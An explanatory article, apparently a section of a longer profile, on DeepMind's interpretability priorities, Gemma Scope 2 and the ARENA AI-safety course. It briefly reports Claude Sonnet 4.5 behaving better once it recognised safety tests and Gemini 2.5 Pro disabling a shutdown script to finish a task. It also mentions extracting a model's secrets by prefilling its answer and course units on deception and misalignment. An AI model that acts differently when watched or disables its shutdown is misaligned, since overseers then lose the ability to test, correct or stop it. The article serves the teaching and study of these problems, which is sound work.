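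Its main example comes from Anthropic. Before Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out, its rate of misaligned behaviour in safety tests unexpectedly fell to 0%, largely because the model had become better at recognising tests. When researchers made a vector for this awareness from a single pair of contrasting prompts and subtracted it from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. Autoencoders did no better than this simple vector. The vector may have contained something that caused bad behaviour, though the DeepMind team doubted it.

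In the team's example, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown script to finish a set of maths problems. The researchers read its written reasoning, without examining its internals, and found that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they told it that shutdown did, it always complied.

The team still thinks autoencoders are good at finding things nobody was looking for. In one project, for example, researchers came across latents that track whether a model can recall facts about a person or thing. But if researchers already know what they want to study, the team recommends building a dataset for it.

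One critic argued in the comments that this approach would steer people away from major discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would change the world, let alone promised results within ten years. In the post, the team concedes that this "might be true" and says its members disagree about how much curiosity-driven work to do. But they argue that researchers already favour such work because they enjoy it, so the next person to join the field should probably do something more practical. They also suggest limiting open-ended exploration to about two weeks before looking for a test, although researchers can decide to continue.

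Another commenter doubted that current models are good stand-ins for future ones. Researchers can sometimes extract a model's secrets by writing the start of its answer, but a more capable model might notice the trick. The commenter suggested training models to expect this trick. A team member agreed that artificial models could test a specific prediction like this, but preferred real ones where possible. The team member also doubted that open-ended exploration of artificial models would reveal much about future systems.

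Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, defended the original goal of fully understanding neural networks in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He argued that the field was making plenty of progress towards simpler circuits that accurately describe what a model does. He also thought that understanding the mechanism could make it much easier to diagnose what was going wrong in a model. A reader replied that full human understanding was unattainable, because AI systems inherit much of the world's detail and no person can hold it all. The DeepMind team thinks a few groups should pursue Gao's goal, but wants them to show that their methods work on practical tasks.

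### Gemma Scope 2

Later in December 2025, the same team released Gemma Scope 2, a set of autoencoders and related tools for Google's Gemma 3 models. McDougall led the project. The tools cover every layer of models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), the team stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion parameters in total.

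This is consistent with the March decision, which was about research into better autoencoders, not their use. In *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, Google DeepMind repeats that such research is no longer a priority but hopes the tools will be useful to others. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) say in *Gemma Scope 2* that good outside research with the first release, for Gemma 2, encouraged them to make another. Autoencoders are expensive to train but much cheaper to use, so a large company can train them once for everyone. The authors were still interested in using them to trace circuits and debug strange behaviour, but were "less excited" about new designs. Their list of open problems includes finding practical tasks on which to compare autoencoders with simple baselines.

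The release also builds on McDougall's part of the March post, which was about latents that are active very often and hard to interpret. An ordinary interpretability score can hide this problem because it averages over all latents equally. McDougall imagined an autoencoder in which most latents each recognise one pair of words, while a small group of uninterpretable latents does all the real reconstruction. Its average score would be excellent, so he recommended also reporting an average that gives frequent latents more weight.

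With Rajamanoharan and Smith, he also changed the training penalty to discourage such latents. The standard version penalises only the average number of active latents, so two latents active on 5% of tokens each receive the same total penalty as one active on 10% and one that is never active. The new version adds a term based on the square of each latent's frequency, which is twice as large for the second pair. McDougall and colleagues used a modified form in Gemma Scope 2 and found that an aggressive setting could eliminate every latent active more than 10% of the time.

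A reader of the March post asked whether the new penalty might make autoencoders look more interpretable but less faithful to what the model represents. Some of the model's own features might be active often and hard to interpret, and the penalty would break them up. The team replied that this was "pretty plausible" and that it would probably have checked further if it had still been working on autoencoders.

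## How is the ARENA course made, what does it teach, and does it work?

Most of ARENA's exercises adapt other people's research and code so that a student can rebuild it in a day or two. The course grew out of MLAB, the Redwood Research bootcamp after which McDougall quit his job, and a deep learning curriculum by the researcher Jacob Hilton. Much of the interpretability material came from Neel Nanda's free tutorials, according to O'Rourke and McDougall's report on ARENA's second run in 2023.

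McDougall wrote or assembled much of the course, and he is careful to credit others. Most of the first chapter builds on MLAB's exercises, David Quarel worked on many of the reinforcement learning sections, and Chloe Li updated and extended a set of exercises on function vectors.

Other people now run the programme. ARENA names James Hindmarch as programme lead and Joly Scriven as operations lead for the eighth run, in May and June 2026. McDougall wrote a new chapter for it, gave a talk in the first week of the main course and took turns as a teaching assistant. In February 2026, when he announced the new material, he said he wouldn't be working on any more in the short to medium term.

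### From working code to exercises

McDougall described his method in July 2024. He starts from working code, ideally a self-contained notebook with visible output, because he sees no reason to make a replication harder than necessary. He then reproduces the result himself, often over one intense weekend, and writes explanations to himself between code blocks. If he doesn't understand something, he works it out and writes that down too. He keeps the code in short, heavily annotated functions, which makes it easier to split into exercises later.

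On the second pass, he imagines a student working through the notebook. To decide what students should learn from a section, he asks what he needed to know to write it. He usually adds a hint where he got stuck. He also likes each section to end with a plot or model output, because that is more satisfying than passing a test.

His exercises on indirect object identification are an example of this. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small predicts "Mary" with a probability of about 68% and "John" with about 2%. Researchers had traced this behaviour to a circuit of 26 attention heads, which they sorted into seven classes. McDougall knew the basics from a talk at MLAB2. He started from the TransformerLens demonstration notebook, in which Nanda tries to replicate the analysis, and used the original paper for the rest.

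The main technique is path patching, a refinement of activation patching. In activation patching, you run a model on one prompt and save its activations, then run it on another prompt and swap in one of the saved values. If the output changes, that part of the model affects it. But the change can reach the output by many routes, because later layers use the outputs of earlier ones. Path patching isolates one route, from a chosen component (the sender) to another (the receiver).

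Suppose you want to know whether a particular head favours "Mary" directly:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and save every head's output.
2. Run it on a similar prompt with three different names, such as "When Anna and Peter went to the store, Susan gave a drink to", and save the outputs again.
3. Run the original prompt once more. Give the chosen head its output from step 2, and hold every other head at its output from step 1.
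4. Measure how much less the model now favours "Mary" over "John".

The change can't affect the other heads' outputs, so the difference doesn't depend on them. In the usual version, the change can still affect the MLPs' outputs. The receiver in this example is the final value of the residual stream, which the model uses to make its prediction.

The receiver can also be an input to a later head. For example, if you have found a head that copies "Mary" to the output, you can patch the path from each earlier head to the copying head's query to see which ones affect where it attends. This takes an extra run, because you have to record how the query changes before inserting only that change into a run on the original prompt.

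While writing this code, McDougall found that path patching had many variants, some quite complicated. The simplest went from one component to the final residual stream, so he made that the first exercise. He eventually combined the variants into a single function that could reproduce the paper's results for a minimal version of the circuit.

He did something similar with the superposition exercises. Anthropic's notebook calculated each feature's dimensionality inside a plotting function, where students would probably have missed it, so he made the calculation a separate exercise.

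McDougall thinks a good exercise set should cover an active area of research (unless it's introductory), teach both theory and coding, and not need too much computing power. The function vectors set does well on theory and coding because students also learn to use nnsight, another library for working with a model's internals. He decided against a set on what he called causal tracing, partly because the area wasn't very active and partly because carefully following one exact algorithm didn't seem very satisfying. He probably meant causal scrubbing, a different method, since he went on to discuss Redwood's work on a model that checks brackets.

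### What the course covers

The whole curriculum is free online. Kaieda (2026), in *I tried out "ARENA," a free curriculum for learning AI safety*, lists 33 exercise sets in five chapters.

| Chapter | Sets | Main topics |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Fundamentals | 6 | PyTorch (a library for building neural networks), image models, optimisation, generative models |
| 1. Transformer interpretability | 12 | Building a transformer, induction heads, probes, sparse autoencoders, circuits |
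| 2. Reinforcement learning | 5 | Learning from rewards, including human feedback on a language model's answers |
| 3. Language model evaluations | 5 | Designing tests, generating questions, building agents, controlling untrusted models |
| 4. Alignment science | 5 | Misaligned behaviour, reasoning models, personas, automated investigators |

In-person participants can't do all of this. They have an optional week on fundamentals, then a week each on interpretability, reinforcement learning and evaluations, mostly working in pairs. They spend the last week on a project of their own.

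McDougall's February 2026 release added eight sets, each with one or two days of work. Three went into the interpretability chapter, and the other five make up the alignment science chapter:

- **Linear probes**, which read a property such as truth or deception from a model's activations
- **Activation oracles**, language models that answer questions about activations
- **Attribution graphs**, which map how features affect each other on a given prompt
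- **Emergent misalignment**, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave much more widely
- **Science of misalignment**, on whether apparent misbehaviour has a more innocent explanation
- **Reasoning model interpretability**, on which steps of a model's written reasoning affect its answer
- **LLM psychology and persona vectors**, on the directions in activation space that correspond to a model's character
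- **Investigator agents**, which test another model over a long conversation

In the linear probes set, students reproduce work by Sam Marks and Max Tegmark that found clear linear structure in models' activations on true and false statements. They then move on to Apollo Research's deception probes and try some other probe designs.

Students first write all the code for attribution graphs from scratch. Their code hooks into the model, runs gradients backwards to measure how strongly each node affects the others, and prunes the graph to a readable size. They then use circuit-tracer, a library that does this for them. This order makes sense because participants complained in 2023 that ready-made libraries hid the details they needed to understand training at scale and reinforcement learning from human feedback.

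The investigator agents set starts with an experiment on AI psychosis, in which one model plays a user and gradually draws a harmful response out of another. Students then build a small version of Petri, a tool that automates this kind of testing, and finish by using Petri itself.

McDougall used to tell students not to use coding assistants. He now generally encourages them to work faster with AI and complete only the exercises that seem worthwhile. He argues that the course still offers things that a paper and a coding agent don't, including tested code and some scepticism about the methods. The emergent misalignment exercises, for example, include a steering experiment that fails, and students have to work out why.

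Kaieda, who is studying the course alone, found it helpful to work through the exercises with Claude Code. Most of the difficulties came from losing track of array shapes, not from the maths.

The Mech Interp Challenges, McDougall's monthly puzzles from 2023 and early 2024, accompany the interpretability chapter but leave much more for the reader to work out. The January 2024 puzzle uses a Caesar cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so a shift of three turns "the" into "wkh". Other puzzles covered addition and cumulative sums.

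### What the surveys found

ARENA's second run lasted six weeks in May and June 2023, and 16 people answered its exit survey. All 16 agreed that they had gained practical skills they would need in their ideal job, 14 of them strongly. Fifteen agreed that they had more valuable connections in the field. Twelve said they were more confident of being a good fit for alignment work, three were neutral and one disagreed.

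Survey participants also rated how well the material was structured, giving the interpretability chapter a median of 9 out of 10, reinforcement learning 6 and training at scale 5. O'Rourke and McDougall thought the lower scores were largely because fewer people had tested the later chapters, and they decided to break up the chapter on training at scale. By the time they wrote their report, OpenAI had hired one participant for its team that tests models for dangerous capabilities, and another had reached the final round of interviews at DeepMind.

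ARENA's eighth run received 571 applications, and 26 people completed it. Twelve of them had or were working towards a doctorate, and eight already had some experience in AI safety. ARENA asked participants to rate their own skills out of 10 before and after the course.

| Skill | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic interpretability | 3.7 | 6.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| Language model evaluations | 3.7 | 7.3 |
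| Identifying circuits | 4.3 | 7.9 |
| Building a one-layer transformer | 6.6 | 9.2 |

Elsewhere in the report, ARENA gives the final interpretability score as 6.3. Participants rated their enjoyment at 8.8 on average, compared with 9.7 in ARENA's seventh run and 8.9 in its sixth. Some said they and others got through only about half of the interpretability material, and around ten criticised the morning lectures, most often for being rushed.

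Participants also estimated how long it would have taken them to learn the same material alone. Their average estimates for the four taught weeks were 2.6 weeks for fundamentals, 2.4 for interpretability, 3.3 for reinforcement learning and 1.3 for evaluations, a total of 9.6 weeks. By these estimates, the course more than halved the time they needed, though it saved them very little on evaluations. One participant thought the main benefit was the structure and motivation to do the work, rather than speed.

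The survey results are all self-reported, and ARENA had no comparison group. They are good evidence that participants liked the course and felt more capable afterwards, and they are useful for finding weak chapters. They can't show how much participants' skills improved, or how much participants would have learned by spending the five weeks another way. ARENA chose about 30 people from 571 applications, and people that strong would probably have made progress anyway.

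Self-ratings can also shift as people learn more about a subject, so ARENA asked participants how accurate their first ratings had been. Most thought the ratings were about right, but a significant minority said they had underestimated themselves, which would make the real gain smaller than the reported one. In 2023, O'Rourke and McDougall already wanted better measures than self-reporting, including standard criteria for judging projects. ARENA already gives applicants a coding test, so it could set a similar one at the end of the course. It could also follow up with people who narrowly missed a place.

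The job figures need the same caution. At the end of the eighth run, six participants had confirmed full-time jobs in AI safety, but all six had their offers before the course began. Most participants with offers at the end of the fifth run also had them before it began. Another six participants in the eighth run were in hiring processes, and two of those processes came about through the course or the office that hosted it. ARENA counts these two as "counterfactual placements", although neither person had been offered the job yet.

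Earlier participants have gone on to organisations including Apollo Research, METR and the UK's AI Security Institute, so ARENA plausibly helps people enter the field. But the figures don't show how many would have got there without it.

### Funding and the latest run

ARENA doesn't charge participants, so it depends on grants. An early grant from Open Philanthropy was for $18,800. Longterm Wiki's *Conjecture* also lists $223,569 for the AI company Conjecture to host the programme. Later grants to ARENA itself were much larger. Open Philanthropy's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* (2024) lists £245,895 for July 2024, and Good Ventures' *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* (2025) lists £845,790 (about $1.04 million) for January 2025. Open Philanthropy has since become Coefficient Giving, which also supported the eighth run.

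ARENA scheduled its ninth run, the latest announced, for 5 October to 6 November 2026 in London, with about 30 places. It offered travel, accommodation and meals, but no stipend. The topics listed for the interpretability week include steering vectors, linear probes and "pragmatic interpretability", but not sparse autoencoders, which the eighth run covered. The list may be incomplete, but it fits DeepMind's change of direction.

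### Does it train people for the wrong work?

In his reply to the reader who worried that ARENA's graduates might make AI more capable, McDougall also pointed out that every participant in the 2023 run had chosen a project related to alignment. Their median estimate of their chance of pursuing a career in technical AI safety was over 70%, though he admitted that such answers might not be reliable.

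Another commenter was more worried that people might reluctantly take capabilities jobs because safety work is less stable and pays less. A participant from the second run then replied below ARENA's report that there was a good chance they would do this within a year. They wanted to work on alignment, but had spent several months with little or no funding. They thought McDougall had taken reasonable steps, and that any course that produced competent researchers would carry the same risk.

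This case exposes a gap in McDougall's answer, though one case doesn't show how common the problem is. Selecting people who care about safety doesn't help much if nobody will pay them to work on it. McDougall said that the number of participants who later work on capabilities could change his mind, but surveys on the last day of the course can't measure that. In the eighth run, 25 of the 26 participants had a safety job or intended to look for one, but this is weak evidence of where they will be in two or three years.

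The other criticism is about the kind of safety work the course encourages. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023) argues that too many junior researchers go into interpretability when other work would probably reduce risk more. One of its examples is ARENA's second run, in which 14 of the 16 final projects were about interpretability.

McDougall pushed back strongly. He said the projects were mainly meant to give people engineering skills and experience working in groups, not to turn them into safety researchers. Many participants chose interpretability because they were spending time around people doing interesting work in it. He added that during the course, some participants' views of interpretability had improved and others' had worsened, while their views of technical safety work as a whole had improved more consistently.

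His point about the purpose of the projects is only partly convincing, because a project could easily influence what someone did next, whatever its purpose. Several participants continued theirs long after the course ended, and the exit survey asked whether the projects had prepared people for independent research.

McDougall conceded that the course had arguably focused too much on interpretability. He and O'Rourke went further in their report, writing that the course could be "a lot more balanced" and that teaching material from programmes like ARENA was part of the reason interpretability was so popular with new researchers. Interpretability's share of the taught course has since fallen, from eight of 24 days in 2023 to one of four weeks in 2026. It is still the largest chapter online, and nine of the 26 participants in the eighth run named it as their favourite part of the course, more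 than chose any other part.
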